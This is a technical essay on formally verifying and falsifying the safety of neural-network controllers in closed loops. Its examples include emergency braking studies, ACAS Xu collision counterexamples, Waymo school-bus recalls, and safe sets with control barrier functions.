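Suppose the robot's network misses the box in 1% of frames, independently each time. The probability of getting all 300 frames right is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so there is about a 95% chance of at least one error in half a minute. Most of these errors would do little harm, because the network would make only about three per run, nearly always separated by correct frames. The chance of missing the box in any particular ten consecutive frames would be one in 10²⁰.

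Now suppose that the network makes no errors in 99 runs out of 100, and in the other run it misses the box in all 300 frames. The average error rate is still 1%, or three errors per run. The chance of at least one error in a run has fallen from 95% to 1%, but the robot is far more dangerous because in one run out of 100 it never brakes for the box.

Real errors probably lie between the two cases, but there is good reason to expect them to cluster, because consecutive frames show almost the same scene in the same light. Whatever caused an error in one frame is usually still there in the next. In the lane-change simulation, for example, the orange car stayed orange for the whole approach. A decision proof has to distinguish the two robots, which an error rate measured on separate photographs cannot do.

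### The claim needs models of physics and sensors

An engineer can prove a classifier's local robustness from the network's weights alone. A proof about how a robot brakes on a hospital floor also needs a model of the floor's friction, which can't be read from a file, and a model that relates the robot's position to the image its camera will record.

Leahy and colleagues consider a rule that a robot should stop at least ten feet from any pedestrian it sees. Checking the rule requires describing how the robot perceives a pedestrian in its sensor signals, decides what to do, and carries out the decision. Engineers describe these three steps in different terms. Leahy and colleagues think verification within any one step may be feasible, and that the difficulty lies in connecting the description of one step to that of the next.

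The physics of an embodied agent is easier to model than its sensors. A few numbers describe a braking vehicle, and mechanics has dealt with them for centuries. By contrast, Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018) note in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* that there are 256 to the power of 1.8 million possible colour images of 1000 by 600 pixels. A label proof also needs a sensor model if it is to cover the pictures a camera will really take, so most of the difficulty is common to both kinds of verification. However, a local robustness proof can be complete without a sensor model, even if it is then of limited use, while a proof about the whole loop requires some assumption about what the sensors deliver.

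### Other agents react

How people behave around a robot depends on what it does, so recordings made with one policy may not show how people will respond to another. For example, a nurse may step in front of a robot because she saw it slow down, whereas a box would stay where it is.

An engineer can verify that a robot is safe around people without predicting what they will do. The engineer assumes a limit on how fast people move, treats their movements as part of the disturbance w, and requires the robot to stay safe whatever they do within that limit. Proofs for moving obstacles often take this form. But the robot then has to allow for everyone making the worst possible move at once, so it may hardly move in a busy corridor. To let it make progress, designers usually narrow the limits with predictions about what people are likely to do, and the guarantee then depends on how accurate those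 predictions are.

### Some harm is permanent

The network can correct a wrong label in the next frame, but the robot can't undo a collision. An error rate that is excellent for sorting photographs may therefore be unacceptable for driving.

A theorem about a fatal crash need not be longer than one about a scratched bumper, but permanence still makes a decision harder to verify. It makes u large, which removes the condition that kept the growth of errors linear. It also makes evidence other than proof harder to get. An engineer can let a classifier fail on a million stored pictures without hurting anyone. Leahy and colleagues consider a requirement of less than one accident per million hours of driving, and point out that collecting enough real-world data to check it would mean running unverified vehicles on the road for a long time.

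### Misclassifications in a braking system

If these premises are right, correct labels and safe behaviour should not always occur together in practice. Dreossi and colleagues studied this in an automatic emergency braking system, in which a neural network checks the camera image for obstacles and a controller applies the brakes. The specification required the car to always stay at least 2 metres from the obstacle.

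Dreossi and colleagues start by analysing the system twice without the network, once as if the classifier were always right and once as if it were always wrong, to find the situations in which the car keeps its distance. Some situations are safe either way, for example because the obstacle is too far off to matter. Others end in a violation even with perfect labels. The rest are safe with a perfect classifier but unsafe with a completely wrong one, and the researchers call these the region of uncertainty. They need to search only this region for images the network gets wrong.

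The shortcut assumes that a classifier is most dangerous when it is always wrong. That is plausible for a car approaching one obstacle, where every missed frame means less braking. The assumption would be riskier in traffic, where an occasional false alarm could cause a rear-end collision.

The search varied the position of another vehicle and the brightness of the scene, and found images in which Inception-v3, a network trained on ImageNet, misclassified the vehicle. In one image, the vehicle was too far away to be a hazard. In another, it was slightly on the wrong side of the road and near enough to cause a possible violation. An accuracy score counts each as one error, although, as Dreossi and colleagues write, "not all misclassifications are made equal".

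In a second experiment, high test accuracy did not guarantee that a car would avoid collisions. Dreossi and colleagues used a set of 1,000 images to train a small network to recognise a cow on the road, and it reached 95% accuracy on the test set. They connected it to the brakes of a car in a driving simulator, searched over the obstacle's orientation, sideways position and colour, and found arrangements in which the car hit the obstacle. They then added misclassified images to the training data and trained two new versions, which reached about 92% accuracy on the validation set. In the simulator, neither version prevented a collision when the obstacle was placed in one of the bad arrangements.

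After retraining, the car still hit the obstacle, but at a lower speed, because the networks detected it earlier and the brakes came on sooner. A pass-or-fail specification of 2 metres does not record this improvement, although the lower speed would matter to a person standing in the road.

### A car that stopped for a school bus and then drove on

The braking study concerns wrong labels, some of which led to wrong actions. A recall of driverless taxis involved a different failure, in which the car responded to the right object but still did the wrong thing.

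On 22 September 2025, a self-driving Waymo taxi came out of a side street in Atlanta and stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The taxi then drove round the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and down the other side. The US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation that October with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which describes the incident.

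Waymo gave the cause in its recall filing of 10 December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The driving software has features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software could determine that a car yielding to a school bus was in the way, and it "reasoned that it should proceed". The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions connected with the fault. It had already updated every car between 5 and 17 November so that getting out of the way no longer took priority over staying put for a bus with its signals on.

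A proof that the bus detector was robust would not have revealed this fault, because the car was already yielding to the bus. The car also wrongly predicted that it was blocking the bus, and someone who counts prediction as part of perception could blame perception in part. The decision rule seems more at fault, because the car should have stayed where it was even if it had been in the way. The remedy changed the rule's priority between staying and moving out of the way.

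The fault was also hard to see in overall safety figures. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reported that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, including one in which a student was still in the road. The article also reported Waymo's claim of 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates. Both can be true because a car can break a rule meant to protect children without crashing. Waymo believed its fixes were sufficient and, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

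Two months after the update, another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin for a different reason. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes how the car stopped for the bus on 12 January and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, a person in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The decision to pass would have been reasonable if the assistant's label had been correct.

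On 6 November 2026 NHTSA began a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has fixed the defect, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update was complete. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is some evidence of improvement, but a car can pass a school bus illegally without being cited. NHTSA has yet to identify the causes of the later incidents, so it is unclear how many resemble the fault in the recall and how many resemble the one in January.

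Another Waymo recall, from May 2026, also concerned what a car did after detecting a hazard. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane might slow down without stopping.

### Where the decision is the easier case

A label is arguably harder to verify than a decision. Dreossi and colleagues could write their safety rule in one line, but "is a pedestrian" has no such specification. An engineer who wants to prove that a robot avoids collisions at least knows what has to be proved.

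The loop can also stay safe despite many classification errors. In the braking study, whole regions of situations were safe even with a classifier that was always wrong, so a safety proof can ignore errors there that a proof of label correctness would have to rule out. If "decision" means only the policy's output for a given state estimate, verification can be quite easy, as it now is for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. However, the standard checks on those networks cover single outputs, not where the aircraft goes afterwards.

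The advantage in specification holds for collisions but weakens quickly beyond them. None of the incidents behind the school-bus recall involved a collision, so a car could have satisfied "do not collide" and still driven past the stop arm. Leahy and colleagues observe that people expect a human decision-maker to take a "reasonable" course of action but find it very difficult to turn that expectation into requirements for a machine. A Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NHTSA then began investigating whether the car had "exercised appropriate caution" given the time of day and the children nearby, a standard that is no easier to formalise than "pedestrian".

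### In what sense "harder" holds

Neither property implies the other, so the decision property is not simply the label property with extra work added.

Verifying a decision is harder than verifying local robustness, the property verifiers usually prove about a label. A proof about a decision must cover a long sequence of passes through the network instead of one, and it depends on facts about floors, cameras and people that no one can determine from the software.

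The comparison is much less clear if verifying the label means showing that the network recognises every pedestrian it will ever meet. That claim has no precise specification, and a robot may not need it to be true. To stop in time, the braking robot needs its network to detect the box within a certain distance and not miss it for too many frames in a row. This requirement is weaker than correct labels everywhere, but deriving it requires knowing the robot's speed, brakes and policy.

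## Proving the whole loop safe before deployment

Reachability analysis combines the robot's speed, brakes and policy in one calculation. It follows a set of states at once and checks whether any of them can lead to an unsafe state, whereas a simulation follows a single run of the loop.

### Following a set of states

The engineer first chooses R(0), the set of states in which a run may begin, for example every distance between 3.0 and 3.2 metres at a speed of 2 m/s. The next task is to find a set A(0) that contains every action the network could choose in those states, using the same kinds of bounds that verify a label. The dynamics model then gives every state that could follow from a state in R(0), an action in A(0) and an allowed disturbance. These states usually form an awkward shape, so the engineer encloses them in a simple one, such as a box, and calls it R(1). The same steps turn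 R(1) into R(2), and so on:

R(t+1) ⊇ { F(s, a, w) : s in R(t), a in A(t), w within its limits }

If none of the sets up to R(T) overlaps the unsafe states, no run that starts in R(0) can become unsafe within T steps. If one of them overlaps, the result is inconclusive, because that set also contains states that no run reaches. If R(t+1) lies inside R(t), the robot can never leave R(t) after step t, so the proof extends beyond T.

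The analysis can also run backwards. The engineer starts from the unsafe states, works out which states could lead to them in one step, then in two, and so on, and checks whether any of these is a possible starting state.

### Why the boxes grow

Suppose a robot starts up to 1 metre to either side of a corridor's centre line, and at each step its network moves it halfway back to the line. If p is its distance to the right of the line, the action is a = −p/2 and the next position is p + a. After ten steps the robot is within about a millimetre of the line.

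An analysis that uses only boxes gives a very different answer because it ignores how a depends on p. At the start, p is between −1 and 1 and a is between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding the extremes puts the next position between −1.5 and 1.5, as if a robot 1 metre too far right might steer another half metre to the right. Each step multiplies the range by 1.5, so after ten steps the bound is about 58 metres on either side. Interval bounds on a single network lose the link between hidden units in the same way, but in a loop the imprecision compounds because each step starts from the previous step's box.

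One remedy is to split the starting set. With 100 pieces, the final range for each piece is about 1.2 metres wide instead of 115. But a state with two variables needs 10,000 pieces, and one with six needs a trillion. Another remedy is to carry the formula a = −p/2 from step to step instead of the range of a. This gives the exact answer here, but for a real network the formula is only approximate, and carrying it through many steps takes a lot of computation.

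Better algorithms can reduce the growth, but no algorithm can settle every question of this kind. Siegelmann and Sontag's *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets* (1995) shows that a fixed network running in a loop can carry out any computer program. The state is a list of exact numbers with unlimited digits, which can hold the program's entire memory, and each pass through the network performs one instruction. Suppose a state is unsafe if it means the program has stopped. An algorithm that could always tell whether such a loop ever becomes unsafe could also tell whether any given program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. The general problem is therefore undecidable, but the argument depends on unlimited digits and unlimited time. With a ReLU network, linear dynamics and a fixed number of steps, the question is decidable, although answering it may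 take far too long.

### Collisions in a verified system

Checking single outputs can miss a lot, as the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft show. Engineers first computed the system's advisories by dynamic programming on a Markov decision process, but the resulting table was too large, so they trained 45 networks to reproduce it in about a thousandth of the space. Every second, one of the networks takes in the distance, directions and speeds of the two aircraft and outputs one of five advisories: a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second), or "clear of conflict".

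*Reluplex* and many later papers verified input-output properties of these networks. One property requires the network to advise a turn whenever the other aircraft, the intruder, is straight ahead and approaching. Proving this property does not show whether the aircraft will turn far enough or whether the next advisories will undo the turn.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whether two aircraft would collide. They assumed favourable conditions: perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and an aircraft that follows each advisory exactly and immediately. Each run starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (about 18.5 km) apart, just outside the system's range, and fails if they come within 500 feet with no vertical separation.

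Bak and Tran's method works backwards from the collisions. They round each state before the network receives it, and their coarsest grid is 500 feet for position, 100 feet per second for speed and 1.5 degrees for heading. The network can then receive only a finite number of inputs, so they can run it on each one instead of bounding its outputs. They divide the collision states into 1,267,200 pieces. For each piece, they compute exactly which states lead to it one second later under a given advisory, which is possible because flight at a fixed turn rate follows linear equations. They then run the networks on the rounded versions of those earlier states and keep only the states for which the networks would have issued that advisory. They repeat this until either no states remain, which shows that no permitted start leads to that piece, or they reach a state in which the aircraft are more than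 60,760 feet apart, which shows that there is a complete path from a permitted start to a collision.

Bak and Tran found the first paths to a collision within a minute. Rounding might have caused these collisions, so they replayed the starting states on the original networks without rounding, and the aircraft still collided.

In one of these runs, both aircraft are at the same altitude. The intruder comes from behind at 1,100 feet per second, close to the speed of sound. The aircraft the system should protect is flying at 114 feet per second and already moving out of the intruder's path. The starting positions and speeds imply that the two would pass more than 4,000 feet apart if it flew straight on. The system's first seven outputs are "clear of conflict". The eighth, at a distance of about 54,500 feet, is a weak right turn, and the aircraft keeps turning right until it is back in the intruder's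 path. At step 62, the two are 253.5 feet apart.

In another run, which lasts 159 seconds, the intruder is much slower. Shortly before the collision, it passes directly behind the aircraft, so the angle giving its direction jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. The advisory switches from weak left to strong right at the same moment, and Bak and Tran think the jump is the likely cause. A local robustness proof would be unlikely to reveal this fault, because the two situations are almost identical in the air but are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

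Such failures are rare when encounters are drawn at random. Bak and Tran simulated batches of 1.5 million encounters across the whole operating range, and batches with both aircraft at the same altitude averaged about 17 collisions. Earlier simulations with sensor noise and realistic manoeuvres had put the probability of a near collision at about one in 10,000, but they could not show whether the noise or the system was responsible. The closed-loop analysis included no noise, so the system was responsible for the counterexamples it found.

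Bak and Tran also proved safety in a narrower case, where the protected aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. In that range, none of 3.7 million pieces leads back to a permitted start. The proof covers only the system with rounding, so an operator who wanted the guarantee would have to fly that version. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second, so two aircraft approaching each other at more than 1,000 feet per second can pass through the 500-foot zone between checks.

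### Choosing an output property that implies safety

The properties in *Reluplex* were not enough to prevent collisions, but a different input-output property might be. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) shows how to derive one. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for proofs about programs that control physical systems. Mitsch and colleagues had already used it for their theorems about ground robots.

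The method starts with a proof that does not involve the network. Someone writes a control envelope, which lists the actions allowed in each state, and proves that a system that obeys it stays safe forever. The proof comes with an invariant, which is a set of safe states that the system never leaves as long as it obeys the envelope. A verifier then checks that the network chooses an allowed action in every state of the invariant. This check covers only a single pass through the network, so no boxes grow from step to step, but the resulting safety guarantee has no time limit.

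Teuber and colleagues applied the method to a related family of networks that advise aircraft to climb or descend, where the network used depends on the previous advisory. For intruders in level flight, they examined eight previous advisories and proved safety after two of them, "do not climb" and "do not descend", in about 20 minutes each. After the other six, they found thousands of regions with counterexamples. In one case, the networks first advise a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute, then a descent at the same rate, and a near collision follows six seconds later.

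The two proofs do not cover "clear of conflict" advisories, and a partial search with climbing or descending intruders found counterexamples even for those two networks. The method also needs a proven envelope to start from, which earlier researchers had already supplied for aircraft.

### A generated runway

Both aircraft studies give the network the true state as a short list of numbers. When the network works from camera images instead, researchers replace the camera with a model, often called a surrogate, that turns a state into an image. Their proofs then apply to the loop that contains the surrogate.

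Much of this work uses TaxiNet, a network that estimates from a wing camera how far an aircraft is from the centre line and how far its heading is off. A simple rule then steers the aircraft back. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021; Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz of *Reluplex*) replaced the camera with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images while a second network learns to tell them from the training images. The generator takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two random numbers for other variation, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view, and outputs a greyscale picture of 8 by 16 pixels. Joining the generator to the controller gives a single network that existing verifiers can handle, with four inputs instead of 128.

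Katz and colleagues divided the states into 16,384 cells. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any sideways position if its heading error is reasonably small. They also proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. The result was inconclusive when the aircraft was near the edges and pointing outwards.

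The generator had learned from 10,000 simulator images of one 200-metre stretch of runway, so the proof does not extend to rain or to another airport. The researchers measured how well the generator covered those images by calculating the distance from each one to the nearest image it could produce. After seeing the first verification results, they narrowed the range of the generator's random inputs from between −1 and 1 to between −0.8 and 0.8, because some inputs near the original limits produced images with odd artefacts. This was sensible, since the camera would not record such images, but it shows that the theorem depends on a judgement about which images are realistic.

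### Images from known geometry

A learned generator may leave out images that the camera would record. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) avoids this by calculating the images from geometry. The method divides a scene into objects, such as the two arms of a jointed pendulum, and specifies how each object moves in the picture when the state changes. For example, if the first arm's angle is between 45 and 50 degrees, its pixels rotate by an amount in that range. The method then puts an upper and a lower bound on each pixel of each object, combines the objects into one picture, and passes the bounds on to the controller and the dynamics.

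The resulting sets contain every state the simulated system can reach. Estornell and colleagues computed them for three standard control tasks, using colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels, or 30,000 numbers. Bounding images of that size took 4 to 26 seconds per time step. The sets were useful for several steps ahead but grew looser over time, most of all for the second arm.

The guarantee is stronger than one based on a GAN, but it requires the engineer to list every object in the scene and how it moves. This works for a drawn pendulum on a plain background but would be very hard for a hospital corridor with reflections on the floor and people walking past.

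### World models and the emergency brake

World models are networks that learn to predict what an agent will observe. Two recent papers use them as surrogates but differ on how much variation the models should include.

In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that a GAN's random inputs are harmful for verification. These inputs have no physical meaning, so nobody knows how wide their range should be, and a wide range makes the verifier cover images that the camera never produces. Their own model generates exactly one image of 96 by 96 pixels for each state. They train it to produce images that match the simulator's and lead the controller to choose the same actions. On a simulated braking car and three standard control tasks, the bounds on how well or badly a run could go were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than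 with a GAN.

These proofs cover 20 time steps, which is two seconds for the car. The car starts at a little over 6 m/s, 6 to 8 metres from a stopped vehicle. Geng and colleagues compared runs that used the model with runs that used the simulator's own images. For the car, the two differed by about 4% of the state's range on average, and the proof does not account for this difference.

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) object that a model with one image per state leaves out the variation that makes the problem hard. They keep extra inputs but give each one a physical meaning, such as a lighting condition, so an engineer can state which conditions a proof covers. The proof lets these conditions change independently at every step, so it also covers light that flickers from frame to frame, which a real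 scene would not usually require.

They tested their methods on a car that has to stop for a stationary obstacle and makes 20 decisions per second for 11.9 seconds. Its camera images are 32 by 32 pixels. The starting states cover distances from 0 to 60 metres and speeds from 0 to 30 m/s, divided into 10,000 cells. Cai, Fan and Bak had introduced this benchmark in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems Using Composition and Unrolling* (2025), using a GAN to simulate the camera.

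| Camera model | Verification by | Cells proved safe | Cells with a failure | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, greyscale | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| World model, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Working backwards from the collisions accounted for 3,774 of the 6,536 proofs in the second row. Nearly all the unresolved cells in the last row are ones the researchers had not yet analysed.

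The number of cells with failures overstates how often the network is at fault, because most of the failures come from starting states in which no controller could prevent a collision. With the brakes fully on, the benchmark's car slows by 7.93 m/s every second, so it needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 m/s. Repeating this calculation over the whole range of starting states shows that a collision is unavoidable in a little under a third of them.

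Within 10 GPU-hours, the verifier proved 120 cells safe with a small convolutional perception network, but only 10 with the larger attention-based network from the original colour benchmark. The larger network estimated distance more accurately, with an average error of 0.17 metres compared with 0.38 metres for the small one. A designer who wants a proof may therefore have to accept a less accurate network.

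Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their model to the camera it replaces. They measure the similarity between the two on images held back from training, and those images also come from a simulator. For the taxiing aircraft, they measure only this similarity and do not verify the loop.

### Counting errors instead of drawing images

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal, Gopinath and colleagues (2023) run TaxiNet on labelled pictures instead of using a model of images. They count how often the network outputs each estimate for each true state. The result is a confusion matrix with one row per true state and one column per estimate. If the aircraft is left of the line in 1,000 pictures and the network outputs "centre" for 30 of them, that entry is 3%.

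The matrix replaces both the camera and the network. Together with the steering rule and the dynamics, it gives a Markov chain, from which a program called a model checker computes the probability that the aircraft will leave the taxiway. The size of the network and images no longer matters, because the analysis uses only the counts. But the states must fall into a small number of groups, such as "left", "centre" and "right".

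The result is a probability of failure, and its accuracy depends on the pictures. Păsăreanu and colleagues use confidence intervals to account for the limited number of pictures. A larger concern is the Markov chain, which draws a new error at every step with odds that depend only on the current state. Real errors tend to cluster, so the calculated probability may be far too low.

### Searching for failures

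Falsification is a search for a run that breaks the safety rule, as in the lane-changing and emergency-braking tests by Dreossi and colleagues. It needs only a simulator that can run the loop, so it works with networks and images of any size. Like other testing, though, it cannot prove that there are no failures.

Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, made the search for failures more systematic. They placed a grid of about a million states over a 150-metre stretch of the taxiing runway and used a flight simulator to render a 360-by-200-pixel colour image from each state. They ran the controller on each image, then used the resulting actions in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a numerical method from control theory, to estimate all the states from which the aircraft would leave the runway.

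They then repeated the calculation assuming perfect perception, which separated the failures caused by the network from the rest. From some states the aircraft left the runway even with perfect perception. The network added further failures, especially near the runway's edges. When the aircraft was close to an edge and pointing away from the centre, little of the runway was in view and the network's estimates were poor. Katz and colleagues, using a much smaller image, had been unable to tell whether similar states were dangerous or the bounds were too loose.

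The result is still an approximation, since the controller might behave differently between two grid points. But for finding faults it may be more useful than a proof about generated images, because the engineer can see pictures on which the controller fails. Falsification and proof also work well together. Akinwande and colleagues begin with random simulations, which find most of the failures with little computation, and use the analyses that need more computation only on the remaining cells.

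### Can the approach scale?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes applying the same pattern to advanced AI systems in general. Each system would come with a world model that describes how its actions affect the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification within the model. The verifier may instead prove a limit on the probability of harm. The paper's coauthors include Clark Barrett, who worked on the emergency-braking proofs, and Sanjit Seshia, who had earlier doubted that anyone could write a formal specification for recognising people.

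The proposal can use an imperfect model. The model can be cautious and allow more outcomes than the real world does, as when an engineer sets generous limits on a disturbance. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to do much of the work of building models and finding proofs.

Critics doubt that adequate world models are possible. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof concerns symbols, and that whether those symbols match the physical world is a separate, empirical question. He thinks the threats people worry about most, which involve biology and human behaviour, are too complex to model in enough detail, and that nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. A more cautious model does not fully solve this problem, because allowing for every outcome its designers cannot exclude may leave the system with no provably safe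 action.

The camera studies support the critics so far. Verification took hundreds of GPU-hours for one car, one obstacle and images of 32 by 32 pixels. The computation may get easier, since a better verifier reduced the unresolved share of the greyscale benchmark from 38% to zero, and AI tools may speed up such work. But the link between the model and the camera still rests on comparing sample images, which cannot prove that the two match, even with faster computers.

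However, a model that is too incomplete to guarantee safety can still reveal faults. Bak and Tran's model of two aircraft left out wind, pilots and sensor noise, but it exposed a fault that years of input-output verification had missed. A proof of safety needs a model that includes everything that could cause a collision, while a counterexample needs only one run that could really happen, which an engineer can check by replaying it. Dickson's objection is therefore much stronger against guarantees than against using the same tools to find faults.

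## Safe states and safe actions

A proof about a closed loop covers only one policy, so engineers have to repeat it whenever they retrain the network. An alternative is to work out which actions are safe in each state, independently of the policy. This requires only a list of unsafe states and a dynamics model, and the result can restrict any policy, including an unverified one.

### A car that can no longer stop

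A car is 5 metres from a wall and heading for it at 50 km/h. It has not hit anything, so its state is not unsafe. But it will crash whatever it does, because even good brakes need about 10 metres to stop it from that speed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the similar example of a car that is driving towards a cliff and has to slow down long before the edge.

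Three properties are easy to confuse here:

- A state is not unsafe if the agent has not yet broken the safety rule. The car in front of the wall meets this condition.
- A state is in the safe set if it is not unsafe and some action is sure to keep the agent in the set. The car does not meet this condition.
- An action is safe in a given state if every state it could lead to is in the safe set. Even in the safe set, some actions may be unsafe.

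Many sets can fit the definition of a safe set. For example, the states in which a robot stands still in front of a box form a safe set, because the robot can stay where it is. A robot confined to that set would never move, so engineers look for the largest safe set, which forbids the fewest actions. No action is safe from a state outside the largest set. A method is conservative if the safe set it finds is smaller than the largest one.

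### The braking robot at 1.2 metres

A robot moving at speed v and braking at rate b travels v²/(2b) before it stops. At 2 m/s and 2 m/s², this is 1.0 metre. If the robot drives on for one more control period of 0.1 seconds, it covers another 0.2 metres before it can start to brake. Driving on is therefore a safe action only if the path ahead is clear for at least 1.2 metres.

| Distance at 2 m/s | In the safe set? | Safe actions |
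|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.0 m | No | None |
| From 1.0 m to just under 1.2 m | Yes | Brake |
| 1.2 m or more | Yes | Brake, keep going |

If the robot brakes fully at exactly 1.0 metre from the box, it stops with its bumper just touching it. This counts as safe in the calculation, but a real design would add a margin. At 0.5 metres, the robot has not hit anything yet, but it will reach the box at about 1.4 m/s even with the brakes fully on.

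The limits depend on the speed and on the dynamics model. At 1 m/s, the robot needs only 0.25 metres to brake and can keep driving if it has at least 0.35 metres. If worn brakes slow it at only 1 m/s², the limits at 2 m/s become 2.0 and 2.2 metres. A robot whose model doesn't account for the wear would then keep going at 1.5 metres, where it can no longer stop in time.

### Deleting states until nothing changes

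The braking robot is simple enough to solve by hand. For a model with a finite number of states, a computer can find the largest safe set by elimination. It starts with all the states that are not unsafe and deletes every state in which no action is sure to lead to a remaining state. Deleting a state can leave another state with no safe action, so the computer repeats the check until there are no more states to delete.

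In the following five-state example, a robot approaches a box on a floor that may be wet. If the robot stops, it backs away before trying again.

| State | After "go" | After "brake" |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Far | Stopped |
| Far | Middle | Stopped |
| Middle | Near | Stopped or Near |
| Near | Crash | Stopped or Crash |
| Crash | – | – |

Crash is unsafe, so the computer leaves it out from the start. In the first round it deletes Near, because both actions could lead to Crash. In the second round it deletes Middle, where neither action can cause an immediate crash but both could lead to Near. The third round deletes nothing, because braking in Far is sure to stop the robot. The safe set is Stopped and Far. Both actions are safe in Stopped, but only braking is safe in Far. If the floor were always dry and braking always worked at once, the safe set would contain every state except Crash.

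Computer scientists describe the problem as a safety game between the agent, which picks the actions, and the environment, which picks among the possible outcomes. The agent wins if it never visits an unsafe state. The elimination finds the winning region, which is the set of states from which the agent can win whatever the environment does.

Alshiekh and colleagues solve such a game for a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 2 litres per second flow in when the valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve has to stay in each new position for at least three seconds, so the state must include both the water level and how recently the valve moved. The game has 602 states. Its solution forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because 6 litres could flow in before the valve can close again.

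If the real tank's level changes in a way the model rules out, the game counts as a win for the agent, so the solution guarantees nothing from then on.

### Control barrier functions

Speed and distance vary continuously, so a list of states can only approximate them. Control engineers often describe the safe set with a function h of the state instead. The safe set contains the states where h is zero or more, and h falls towards zero as the agent approaches the edge of the set. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, call h a control barrier function if, in every state, some available action satisfies

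dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The left side is the rate at which h changes under that action. On the right side, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, for example α(h) = kh with a positive constant k. Well inside the safe set, h is large and −α(h) is a large negative number, so the agent may approach the edge quickly. As h shrinks, the agent has to approach more slowly. At the edge, where h = 0, the condition becomes dh/dt ≥ 0, so h cannot fall below zero. The mathematician Nagumo proved in the 1940s that this edge condition keeps a system inside a set.

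For the braking robot, a suitable choice is the distance left over after braking, h = d − v²/4, where d is the distance to the box. If the robot can brake at any rate u up to 2 m/s², then

dh/dt = −v + vu/2

Without braking, h falls at the robot's speed, but under full braking it stays constant because the braking distance shrinks as fast as the distance to the box. Suppose k is 1 per second and the robot is 2.0 metres from the box, moving at 2 m/s. Then h is 1, the condition becomes −2 + u ≥ −1, and the robot must brake at 1 m/s² or more. It could continue at 2 m/s without braking only if it were at least 3.0 metres from the box. A larger k lets the robot start braking later, but it must then brake harder.

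With k = 10, the robot may drive on from 1.2 metres, the same limit as before. With k = 20, it may drive on at 1.1 metres, but 0.1 seconds later it is 0.9 metres from the box and cannot stop in time. The theorem assumes that the controller adjusts its command continuously, so an engineer has to allow for the time between decisions.

Some earlier versions of the method did not let h fall anywhere in the safe set. Under that rule, the braking robot would have to brake fully as soon as it moved towards a box, however far away. Ames and colleagues explain that the newer condition is much less restrictive. If any controller can keep the system inside a closed and bounded safe set with a smooth edge, then some α satisfies the condition.

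The difficulty is finding h. For the robot, the obvious choice of h = d fails because braking does not change the distance immediately. At 0.1 metres and 2 m/s, dh/dt is −2 whatever the robot does, but a k of 10 requires at least −1. Automatic methods often restrict the form of h to make the search easier. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) describes one that allows only affine functions, whose safe sets have straight edges, and notes that this makes it overly conservative. For the braking robot at speeds up to 2 m/s, the best straight edge is d = v (in metres and metres per second), which requires 2.0 metres at full speed, twice the true braking distance.

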